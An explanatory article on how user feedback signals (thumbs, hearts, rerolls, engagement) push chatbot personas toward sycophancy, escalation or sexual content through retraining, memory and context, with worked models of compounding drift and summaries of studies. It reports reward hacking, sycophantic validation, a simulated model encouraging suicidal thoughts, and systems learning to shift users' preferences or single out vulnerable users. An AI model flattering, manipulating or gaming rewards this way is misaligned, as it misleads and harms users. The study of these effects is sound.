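# How User Reactions Change Chatbot Personas: Thumbs, Rerolls and Engagement as Feedback

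## Reaction signals and the three ways they reach a chatbot's persona

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Meta AI and the companion app Replika collect users' reactions to their replies. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a heart, ask for a new version of a reply or simply keep talking, and the companies use some of those reactions to shape the chatbots' later behavior. A *reaction signal* is anything a user does that a system can treat as approval or disapproval of a reply. A chatbot's *persona* is its stable character, meaning its tone, attitudes, boundaries and stance toward the user. The question is whether reaction signals push that persona toward flattery, rising intensity or sexual content, and which safeguards can limit this shift while preserving the personalization people want.

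Suppose a man talks to a companion app. Whenever the character answers politely, he presses the reroll button, which replaces the last reply with a new one, until he gets a flirtatious reply, and then he writes back. He never types a request for flirting, but after a week the character flirts from its first line. The company may have retrained its model on the rerolls of thousands of users, the app may have stored a note about his taste, or the model may only be continuing a conversation in which every remaining reply is flirtatious. The cause determines who else gets the flirting and what he would have to do to stop it.

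### What a developer can learn from each signal

Thumbs are the simplest signal, but few users give them, and those who do are unrepresentative. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports that explicit feedback often covers less than a few percent of interactions and comes from people who are either delighted or, far more often, annoyed. In one production system, the raw votes put quality at 34%, while an estimate that corrected for who votes put it at 83%. The raw average estimates E[Y | R = 1], the quality of rated replies, but the developer wants E[Y], the quality of all replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The vote alone does not show whether the user was reacting to a false statement or an unwelcome true one. Upvotes also depend on when a reply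 comes in the conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Meta's character chatbots skip the clarifying question and upvote the final answer or the friendly goodbye.

Hearts are even rarer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users put one on about 0.1% of messages in Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. Hearts are most common in conversations about bonding with the AI, in recommendations and in personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly. A developer can infer the user's mood from a heart with some confidence, but almost nothing about the message's accuracy. Users also seldom reward a refusal, even a correct one.

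Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, lists rerolls among the implicit signals, along with closing the tab and writing an angry message. A reroll can be more useful than a lone thumb because, if the user keeps the new version, the developer has two replies to the same message, one discarded and one kept. But it doesn't show why the user rerolled. The first reply may have been wrong or dull, or the user may have been curious about what else might come or trying to get something the chatbot had declined to write. The data also overrepresents people who reroll often, since someone who rerolls ten times in an evening contributes ten comparisons and a contented user contributes none.

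Written feedback is richer and more common than button clicks suggest. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled 109 real conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages, most of it negative. Praise was rare, and the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. On inspection, the researchers saw that users tended to praise the model for not refusing improper requests. A developer who rewards every praised response would therefore reward some compliance with improper requests.

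Complaints, on the other hand, do help a model repair its replies. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty replies with and without seeing the user's complaint. On real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while a smaller model did so in 53% and 26%. These rates are rough because the automatic judge agreed only weakly with a human annotator on the real conversations. The researchers had also sorted the complaints beforehand, and those results matter more for personas. Only 47.9% of the complaints seemed to apply to everyone who might ask the same question. Much of the rest reflected personal taste, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Such a remark helps a model serve that user but is poor training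 data for a model that serves everyone.

Continuing a conversation, session length and returning the next day require no button, so every user generates these signals, including the large majority who never vote. Meta's developers recorded whether a user wrote again within ten minutes. A new message shows that the reply held the user's attention, but not why. People continue when they are arguing with the chatbot, in distress, or asking again because the first answer was useless, while a person who got what she needed may leave at once. Session length accumulates these ambiguities over a whole conversation. Next-day return is closer to what a company wants from its product but less closely tied to any particular reply, and Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model. They did find that a heart ratio ten percentage points higher on a user's first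 day was associated with 8% higher odds of activity in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and enthusiastic newcomers may simply do more of both.

### How developers train a chatbot after pretraining

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents. This *pretraining* lets it imitate many kinds of speaker. Developers then train it to take on one character, first by having it imitate example replies written by people or other models.

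The developer then trains a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how much people will like a reply. In the standard setup, people choose between two replies to the same conversation x, and training lowers −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where y₁ is the reply they preferred, y₂ is the one they rejected, r is the reward model's score, and σ is a function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one reply scores a point higher than the other, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 73%. Hearts and thumbs often apply to a single reply with no alternative to compare, so the developer trains the reward model to predict whether the reaction will occur. In both cases, any feature of a reply that reliably accompanies approval can raise the score, even if it doesn't make the reply better.

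In *reinforcement learning*, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. Companies usually combine several rewards. OpenAI names correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and notes that the choice of signals and their weights shape the resulting behavior.

*Rejection sampling* is a simpler use of the same scores. The model writes several replies to one message, the reward model ranks them, and the system keeps the best. Developers can fine-tune the model on the best replies, as Lambert describes in *Rejection Sampling*. They can also show the best reply directly to the user, which Lambert calls best-of-N sampling. This doesn't change the model, so the user sees a different persona only because the system has filtered the replies.

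All of this rests on a stand-in for what the developer cares about. As training pushes harder on the reward model's score, real quality tends to improve and then get worse while the score keeps climbing, a pattern Lambert treats as unavoidable with learned rewards. *Reward hacking* is the name for raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. The usual brake is a *KL penalty*, which changes the goal of training from "maximize reward" to

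reward − β × KL(current model, reference model).

The KL term measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, often the model as it stood before this stage of training, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. The penalty limits the size of a change regardless of whether it is good or bad, so a small step toward flattery incurs the same penalty as an equally small step toward candor. If a developer uses each release as the reference for the next, the penalty no longer counts movement from earlier rounds.

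### Three routes from reaction to persona

*Pooled training* uses the reactions of many users to update one model that serves them all. It can change anything that training can change, from the number of emojis to the boundaries on sexual talk. It is slow compared with a chat. Han and colleagues report that one round of reinforcement learning at Meta AI took one to two days on 256 specialized processors, not counting the time needed to collect reactions and test the model. Users can't reverse the result by starting a new chat or clearing the chatbot's memory, because they still get the same model. The developer has to reverse it, as OpenAI did when it took about 24 hours to roll back its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. If the man's companion changed this way, his own rerolls contributed very little, and people who never flirted with it now get the flirtatious version too.

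*Per-user adaptation* changes a chatbot's behavior for one person through a stored profile, a memory, a score, a personal reward model or a small set of weights. Memory systems, as *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes them, extract short notes from a conversation, look up the relevant ones later and insert them into the text the model works from. The effect can begin with the next conversation. It persists across new chats until the user deletes the stored data, which is possible only if the app lets the user find it.

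Stored information about a user can shift a persona without retraining. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students, then had five models give personal advice with and without that material. A memory profile of the user was associated with a 45% rise in over-agreeable advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% from Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% from GPT 4.1 Mini, but no significant change in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured an average rise of about seven percentage points in inappropriate agreement when a matching profile came directly before the question. Neither experiment isolated the effect of a vote or a reroll, and there is less evidence on how much a user's reactions would add to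 a profile's effect.

*Context carry-over* needs neither training nor storage outside the conversation. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the text so far, and Nie and colleagues observe that it strongly mimics the style of earlier turns. Rerolls strengthen this effect because, in the usual design, discarded replies are removed from the text that the model continues. After an evening of rerolling, the man's transcript contains no replies in which the character is merely polite. A persona can change this way within minutes. In a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, which *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews, a model talking to itself drifted significantly within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports their tentative explanation that, as the conversation grows, the developer's opening instructions carry less and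 less weight relative to the later text.

That may not be the whole mechanism. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked a direction in three models' internal activity that corresponds to how much each model behaves like its default assistant. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models near the default, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away from it. The user's latest message was a good predictor of where the next reply would fall along this direction (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but a poor predictor of how far it would move from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). So some of what looks like accumulated drift is a response to the user's latest message, although that message grew out of the conversation.

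A fresh conversation clears carried-over context, unless a memory feature brings it back. Fixes within the same conversation are less dependable. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner during long coding sessions. Compaction, in which the software condenses a long history to save space, did not reliably restore that manner. Inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its role restored it in nearly all the models measured, though control exchanges suggest that much of the effect may come from the interruption itself. It is unknown whether such a reminder would also work on a chatbot that has been playing a romantic partner for a month.

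The routes can also affect one another. If a chatbot starts flirting only because of the conversation's context and the user reacts with a heart, the next round of pooled training may include that reply as an approved example.

### Persona drift and the unwanted outcomes

*Persona drift* is a change in the persona over time that neither the developer nor the user asked for. Researchers often define it without reference to the user's wishes. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes a gradual move away from the personality the provider specified, and Ding and colleagues count any change in observable manner relative to a matched comparison. These definitions suit measurement, but they can group a chatbot that turned romantic at an adult user's explicit request with one that turned romantic on a bereaved user looking for company. The man with the reroll button falls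 between these two cases. The flirting follows his choices within one evening, but he has not asked for it on the night he wants to talk about his father's illness, and other users of the same model have not asked for it at all.

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or praising the user when correction or resistance is called for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues insist on the second condition because agreeing with a true claim or respecting a genuine preference is not a fault. Counting how often a chatbot agrees is therefore a poor measure of sycophancy, because someone has to judge whether the user was right. Jain and colleagues distinguish flattering the user's self-image from adopting the user's viewpoint, such as by explaining the news from the political side the user favors.

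*Escalation* is a step-by-step rise in a conversation's intensity, such as its anger, risk, intimacy or delusion. Each reply may be only a little stronger than the last, so a reviewer who looks at single replies can miss it. Lu and colleagues saw some users escalate conversations slowly and deliberately, while other conversations went wrong because of their subject, without any such intent. In one of their simulations, with a user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

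*Sexualization* is a shift toward sexual content, especially when the user did not ask for it. Engagement signals are unreliable here because a user who replies within ten minutes to object still counts as having continued the conversation.

Most of the published evidence on how reactions change personas concerns pooled training. A live test of a retrained model compares groups of users who received different models, so a more flattering tone in one group does not show that any one person's heart reactions changed that person's own companion. An experiment with stored profiles can show that a chatbot adapts to one user, but not whether the company ever trained on that user's votes. Readers need to know which route a claim about a particular product refers to before they can tell which evidence applies.

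## How a slight user preference compounds

The man with the reroll button rejected every polite reply, but a much weaker preference can move a chatbot nearly as far if the developer trains on it repeatedly. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies are escalating and the rest are mild. A user keeps every escalating reply and rerolls a third of the mild ones. The user is then 1.5 times as likely to keep an escalating reply as a mild one (1 versus 2/3).

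The effect is easiest to follow in odds, the ratio of escalating replies to mild ones. The chatbot writes them at odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Among the replies the user keeps, the odds are 1.5 times higher, or 0.079, which means that 7.3% of kept replies are escalating. If the developer trains the next version to imitate the kept replies, that version starts at 7.3%, and the same user with the same habit multiplies the odds by 1.5 again:

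odds after t rounds = 0.053 × 1.5^t

After five rounds, 29% of replies are escalating. After ten, 75% are, and the odds of an escalating reply are about 58 times what they were at the start. The first round adds only 2.3 percentage points, while the middle rounds add about ten each, so a developer who checks after one or two rounds sees little to worry about.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version of this result. Their motivating example was image generators that offer several pictures and let the user pick one. If each new model learns only from the picks, the models converge on the outputs that users rated highest among those the first model could produce, and everything else disappears. When they repeatedly retrained an image generator on pictures selected for looking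 like airplanes, it ended up producing almost nothing else. In a second experiment, they selected pictures that a classifier recognized with confidence, whatever the subject, and the mix of subjects still became increasingly uneven. Similarly, if a chatbot's livelier replies escalate more often, users who keep the livelier reply may increase escalation without wanting it.

### Fixed and moving reference models

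Most developers don't simply imitate kept replies. They maximize a reward minus the KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. The ideal solution to that problem has a known form:

new policy(y | x) ∝ reference policy(y | x) × exp(reward(x, y) / β)

Here the policy is the model's probability of giving reply y to conversation x, and β is the strength of the penalty. If we divide the formula for an escalating reply by the formula for a mild one, we find that training multiplies the odds of the escalating reply over the mild one by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their rewards. This factor is 1.5, as in the example, when Δ/β is about 0.405.

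The result of the second round depends on which model is the reference. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, every round starts from 5% and ends at 7.3%. If each round's model becomes the reference for the next, the second round starts from 7.3%, and ten rounds lead to 75%. Ferbach and colleagues showed that t rounds of retraining on users' picks amount to a single round of KL-penalized training with β = 1/t, in the limit where users choose among very many candidates. A developer who updates the reference each round may therefore believe that the penalty is constant, although it weakens every round relative to the original model.

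A third arrangement mixes fixed data into every round. If half of each training set is kept replies and half is replies from the original model, the share of escalating replies levels off at 8.9%. If only a tenth comes from the original model, the share levels off at 72%.

| Training setup | Start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept replies only, or a reference updated each round | 5% | 7.3% | 29% | 75% |
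| KL penalty against the original model | 5% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Half kept replies, half replies from the original model | 5% | 6.2% | 8.2% | 8.8% |

The formal guarantees for mixing require a lot of fixed data. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, allowed for raters who disagree and choose inconsistently. Without fixed data, the process still converges, but small errors in the reward can change where it ends up. With two candidates per choice, they proved that there is a single stable outcome when more than half of the data is fixed, though a smaller share may be enough in practice.

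A fixed reference is not a complete safeguard either. The 7.3% rises to 10.6% if β is halved or the reward difference doubles, and to 75% in a single round if β is one-tenth as large. The reward difference can also grow, because developers often retrain the reward model on the latest chatbot's replies. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyzed this arrangement in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The chatbot drifts toward replies that the reward model overrates, those replies fill the next set of training data, and retraining can reinforce the original error. They reduced the problem in a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, by penalizing replies that would push the next reward model toward overrating them. Their smaller experiments suggest that the failure is most likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people value.

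Developers have reasons to move the reference anyway. Many use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model but still measures change from a reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that replies tend to get worse as the model moves away from a fixed reference, and cites one comparison in which an updated reference gave better results. But *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that any bias picked up in one round carries over into the next round's reference and may grow. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of image models, a freely updated reference eventually lost its ability to produce good images and stopped restraining the model, so the researchers compromised by letting the reference move only a limited distance from the original. Meta also compromised,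 using a moving average as the reference for its character chatbots.

### Whether the model can tell users apart

Now suppose that only 2% of users, rather than all of them, reroll mild replies, and the rest keep whatever they get. Each message yields one kept reply, and the developer trains one model on all of them. If nothing in the conversation indicates which kind of user is writing, the 2% have little effect. The first round raises the share of escalating replies from 5% to 5.05%, and ten rounds raise it to about 5.5%.

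If the model can recognize these users, averaging their feedback with everyone else's no longer protects them. Training then works as if there were two separate chatbots, and after ten rounds the 2% get escalating replies 75% of the time while everyone else stays at 5%. The company's overall figure would be 6.4%, less than a percentage point above the figure for the model that can't tell users apart, so someone watching only that number could easily miss the change in the 2%.

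The model doesn't need a name or an account number to tell users apart. It could use a stored profile, and it might be able to use the way a person writes, if that reliably goes with the habit. Researchers have since trained a model that learned to single out a vulnerable 2% of simulated users. But models don't always separate users this cleanly. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model on ratings pooled from many people and another that also learned a small set of numbers for each person. When 530 of the raters came back two years later and talked to both without knowing which was which, they preferred the personalized model only marginally. A few old ratings may be too few to tell people apart, whereas a companion app can collect thousands of recent reactions from one user.

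Averaging also protects less when a few people use the chatbot heavily. If the same 2% of users write a fifth of all messages, and the developer weights every message equally, the indistinguishable case reaches about 12% after ten rounds instead of 5.5%. Counting each user once would bring that figure back down.

### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

The factor of 1.5 came from an invented habit. For sycophancy, researchers have worked out where such a factor comes from and measured its direction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, considered messages in which a user expresses a false belief and divided the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. Under KL-penalized training, the odds of agreement are multiplied by

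average of exp(reward / β) over agreeing replies ÷ average of exp(reward / β) over correcting replies

If this ratio is above 1, training increases sycophancy. When the penalty is strong and the model moves only a little, the ratio is above 1 if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections, and not otherwise. When the penalty is weak, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can raise it above 1 even if corrections have the higher average. In either case the model must be unsure to begin with, because one that almost never agrees with a given falsehood changes very little in a single round.

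To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of several factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, agreement became more common as the researchers chose the best-scoring reply from larger batches, while on the rest it became rarer. The overall effect of preference training therefore depends on which kinds of questions users ask. Because the researchers told the model whether to agree or correct, the 30–40% figure doesn't measure how often a chatbot would flatter users unprompted.

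Shapira and colleagues trace the reward difference to the people who compare replies. A rater who shares a user's mistaken belief will tend to prefer the reply that confirms it. They therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also judges the answer. Nearly every thumbs-up and reroll in a deployed chatbot comes from that person, so user reactions may be a riskier source of feedback than paid raters.

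The same mathematics gives the smallest correction that prevents the increase. In the escalation example, the developer would subtract 0.405 × β from the reward of every escalating reply, which cancels the factor of 1.5 and leaves the share at 5%. For sycophancy, the developer has to detect when a reply endorses a false belief, even if it does so only by leaving out evidence against that belief. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may fail once a model trains against it.

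Measurements of trained models are less clear than the theory. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 checkpoints from before and after this kind of training and attributes part of the disagreement between earlier studies to the usual measure, which is how often a model changes its answer after the user objects. That rate depends on both how strongly the objection sways the model and how firmly the model held its answer, and the training mostly changed the firmness. A rise in changed answers may therefore partly reflect lower confidence rather than a stronger tendency to adopt the user's opinion.

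### When the chatbot changes what the user wants

The user's reactions change the chatbot, and its replies may also change what the user likes, creating a second feedback loop. Suppose our user gets used to intensity and gradually goes from rerolling a third of mild replies to rerolling half. The factor then rises from 1.5 to 2, and ten rounds with a moving reference end at about 93% instead of 75%. With a fixed reference, the same change in taste leads to just under 10%.

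Researchers first studied this loop in recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show. Such a system can predict clicks better by learning people's tastes or by making those tastes more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when a learning program adopts the second method. In their simplest tests, ordinary short-sighted learners did not use it, but they did when the researchers trained several side by side and periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. This selection can favor a learner that has changed its users, even though no learner has that as its goal. In a simulated news service, it made users' interests shift earlier, faster and further.

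A company runs a similar outer round when it tests several chatbots on live users and keeps the one with the best retention. Krueger and colleagues tried to block the effect by rotating learners among separate environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. Rotation worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation, which they had designed to allow influence.

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, showed that an outer round isn't necessary when the learner plans ahead. A standard reinforcement learning method, which counts future rewards as well as immediate ones, learned to make recommendations that shifted its simulated users' preferences. Because those users were simple, the experiment shows that a common method can learn this strategy, but not how easily real people's preferences change.

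If preferences can change, it also becomes unclear whose preferences the system should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, because he doesn't yet want it. Seeing it makes him a believer, and each later one earns the system 100 points. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur and plans at least three steps ahead, its best strategy is to convert him. A system that follows his original preferences would not convert him, but if he had started out as a believer, it would keep him one.

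Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve this. It rules out influence that takes a long time to work, but not clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately and reduces trust later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for such a system. Each one either left some incentive for unwanted influence or was so cautious that the best policy was often to do nothing. They compare the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences to a goal that counts only the person's final judgment, which the chatbot's reply may have influenced. A heart that a user presses at the end of a long, intimate conversation may likewise reflect the chatbot's influence.

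*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines both loops in one model. In each round, users pick outputs, the developer retrains on the picks, and the users' preferences move toward whatever the new model typically produces. If none of the training data stays fixed, the system can settle on a single kind of output, and which kind depends on the starting point. When simulated users began by preferring airplanes, an image generator went from about 10% airplanes to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they began by preferring cats, it moved toward cats. When 90% of the training data stayed fixed, both runs kept a nearly even mix.

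The first loop probably caused most of that movement. In the main experiments, preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output per round, and other settings mainly changed how fast the preferences shifted. The proof of lock-in also covers only systems that already strongly favor one output. The second loop's clearest effect is on the safeguard, because guaranteeing a single stable outcome requires more fixed data when preferences can move.

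Users' beliefs can shift even if nobody trains the chatbot on their reactions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and a chatbot that sometimes chooses its answer to validate what she has just said. She can become confident of something false even though the chatbot isn't trying to persuade her of anything. Evidence from real conversations is more tentative. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found some loss of conceptual diversity in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, around the release of new model versions, and describes this as partial support for a feedback loop between users and chatbots.

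*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in any one step. Both limits are relative to how those preferences would have developed under a baseline system, which is hard to know. For a companion app, it would mean estimating what a user would want now if the app had behaved differently for months.

### Where the example is too simple

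The example assumes that the user never tires of escalation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested something close to this assumption in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted how strongly a model sought or avoided a relationship with the user, and about 2,000 British adults talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants also preferred moderate warmth to the most intense kind.

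If the preference in the example faded in the same proportion over its ten rounds, the share of escalating replies would reach about 46% instead of 75%. A preference for moderate intensity could stop the increase earlier, because users would begin to reroll replies that went too far. The comparison is loose, since warmth is not escalation and the researchers assigned people to a version instead of letting them choose. In a growing app, newcomers' initial enthusiasm can also keep the pooled preference strong even as individual users' preferences fade. In the trial, attachment grew while enjoyment fell. Participants felt sadder each week when their conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Ratings might therefore weaken while return visits continue to reward the same behavior.

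The example also omits competing rewards, although developers normally combine several rewards. In the formula, rewards add and their effects on the odds multiply. If a safety reward cuts the odds of escalation by a quarter each round, the net factor is 1.125 per round, and escalation reaches about 15% after ten rounds. A cut of one-third cancels the users' preference exactly, and a larger cut reduces escalation below its starting point. A modest change in the weights can therefore determine whether escalation rises or falls, and adding a reward for user approval can upset an existing balance.

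Finally, the example leaves out users who object to escalation. Suppose half the users have the original habit and the other half do the reverse, keeping every mild reply and rerolling a third of the escalating ones. Ten rounds still raise the share of escalating replies from 5% to about 9.5%. When escalating replies are rare, the first group adds 2.3 points in a round and the second removes only 1.6, because it sees few replies to reject. To hold the share steady, the second group would have to reroll escalating replies at a higher rate than the first group rerolls mild ones.

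## What people's ratings favor

Feedback can teach a chatbot to flatter only if people reward flattery. The calculations in the previous section assumed that they do, but the evidence is uneven and depends on what the user is claiming, who rates the reply and what the rater hopes to hear.

### Deserved and undeserved agreement

Counting how often people prefer the more agreeable reply doesn't show whether they favor unwarranted agreement, because sometimes the user is right and the chatbot should say so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta built an automated grader to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. The grader, a language model, first classifies each claim in the user's message as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of values or faith, or impossible to verify. It then rates the chatbot's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to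 explicit validation (6).

A reply counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correction, even if it never tells the user "you're right". In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. A reply that calls the science "complex and still debated" counts as agreement because it doesn't correct the false premise. The grader also records strong challenges to valid claims as inappropriate pushback. On 299 test replies, its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human raters 92% of the time. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged a reply that most of the raters accepted, so it is somewhat strict.

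The researchers ran the grader on three public collections of human choices between replies. For HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, an open website, real users vote between two replies that usually come from different models. For Community Alignment, a dataset for studying diverse values, annotators in five countries chose among four replies. Together these yielded 41,783 graded examples in which the user made at least one claim. The main measure was

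gap = P(preferred reply is more agreeable) − P(preferred reply is less agreeable)

In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

| Gap in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
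| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these results weaken the claim that models learn to flatter because annotators like agreement. That claim predicts a broad preference for validation, clearest where the user needs correcting, but many of the positive gaps appeared where the user was right. Preferred replies were barely more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were also less likely to contain inappropriate pushback, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena. Some of what looks like a preference for agreement is therefore a dislike of unwarranted correction, which a developer would want the model to learn.

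One exception to the averages matters for any chatbot that gives personal advice. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid moral claim or misjudged a conflict with someone else, the gap was 23.4 points, but in Community Alignment it was slightly negative. Moral and interpersonal claims of every kind occur in only 18% of the Arena examples, so even a strong preference there barely changes the overall figure.

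The Arena result fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also judges the answer. But the overall gap is largest in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers were only playing the role of the user. The datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions, and an agreeable reply on Chatbot Arena may have won because it came from a better model. Language doesn't explain the contrast, since the gap in the English part of Community Alignment was only 0.7 points. Grading with two other models gave overall gaps in the same direction. But when any two graders compared the same pair of replies for agreeableness, with ties allowed, their results matched only 54–61% of the time, so the figures for individual types of claim are rougher than the totals.

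Even deserved agreement can cause problems in training. A reward model is trained on which reply won, not on whether the user's claim was valid. If agreement usually wins because users are usually right, the model may learn to reward agreement itself, even with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training a model on the three datasets.

They did test another source of the same pressure, the written rubrics an AI judge uses to score replies. From 3,602 values and value categories, they chose 20 that seemed likely to favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write a rubric for each. The social harmony rubric rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, trained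 on these rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for versions trained on rubrics favoring the opposite values, a difference of 2.95 points. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. A company can therefore introduce some sycophancy without collecting user ratings, although this effect was smaller than the seven-point rise the researchers measured when they gave models a matching user profile.

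### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

The preference datasets contain whatever replies the models wrote. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) controlled the replies and focused on the kind of conversation where the Arena gap was widest. They first found that, across 11 widely used models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

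In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read a reply that endorsed the poster's behavior or one that criticized it. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. Participants then rated the reply and their own conduct, mostly on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the endorsing reply.

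| Experiment | Quality of reply | Would use it again | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, 804 people | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI, 801 people | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own dispute, live chat, 800 people | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the endorsing chatbot more. In the live chat, their trust in its competence was 8% higher and in its integrity 9% higher. But their judgment of the dispute was worse, at least where outsiders had found the person at fault. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted a fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

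For training, the size of the quality difference matters as much as its direction. The 95% confidence interval in the live chat, 0.27 to 0.66, implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random rating of the endorsing chatbot would exceed a random rating of the critical one about 59% of the time, which is odds of about 1.4 to 1. That is close to the invented factor of 1.5 that raised the share of escalating replies from 5% to 75% over ten rounds.

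That estimate probably overstates the pressure in ordinary use, because the experiment compared two extremes. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that, for the live chat, they told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Most friends disagree more gently than that. The experiment had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The live conflicts were also ambiguous, and no outsider had judged them, so some participants may have marked down the critical chatbot because it condemned them unfairly. The first two experiments avoid that problem, since other people had already judged the behavior to be wrong.

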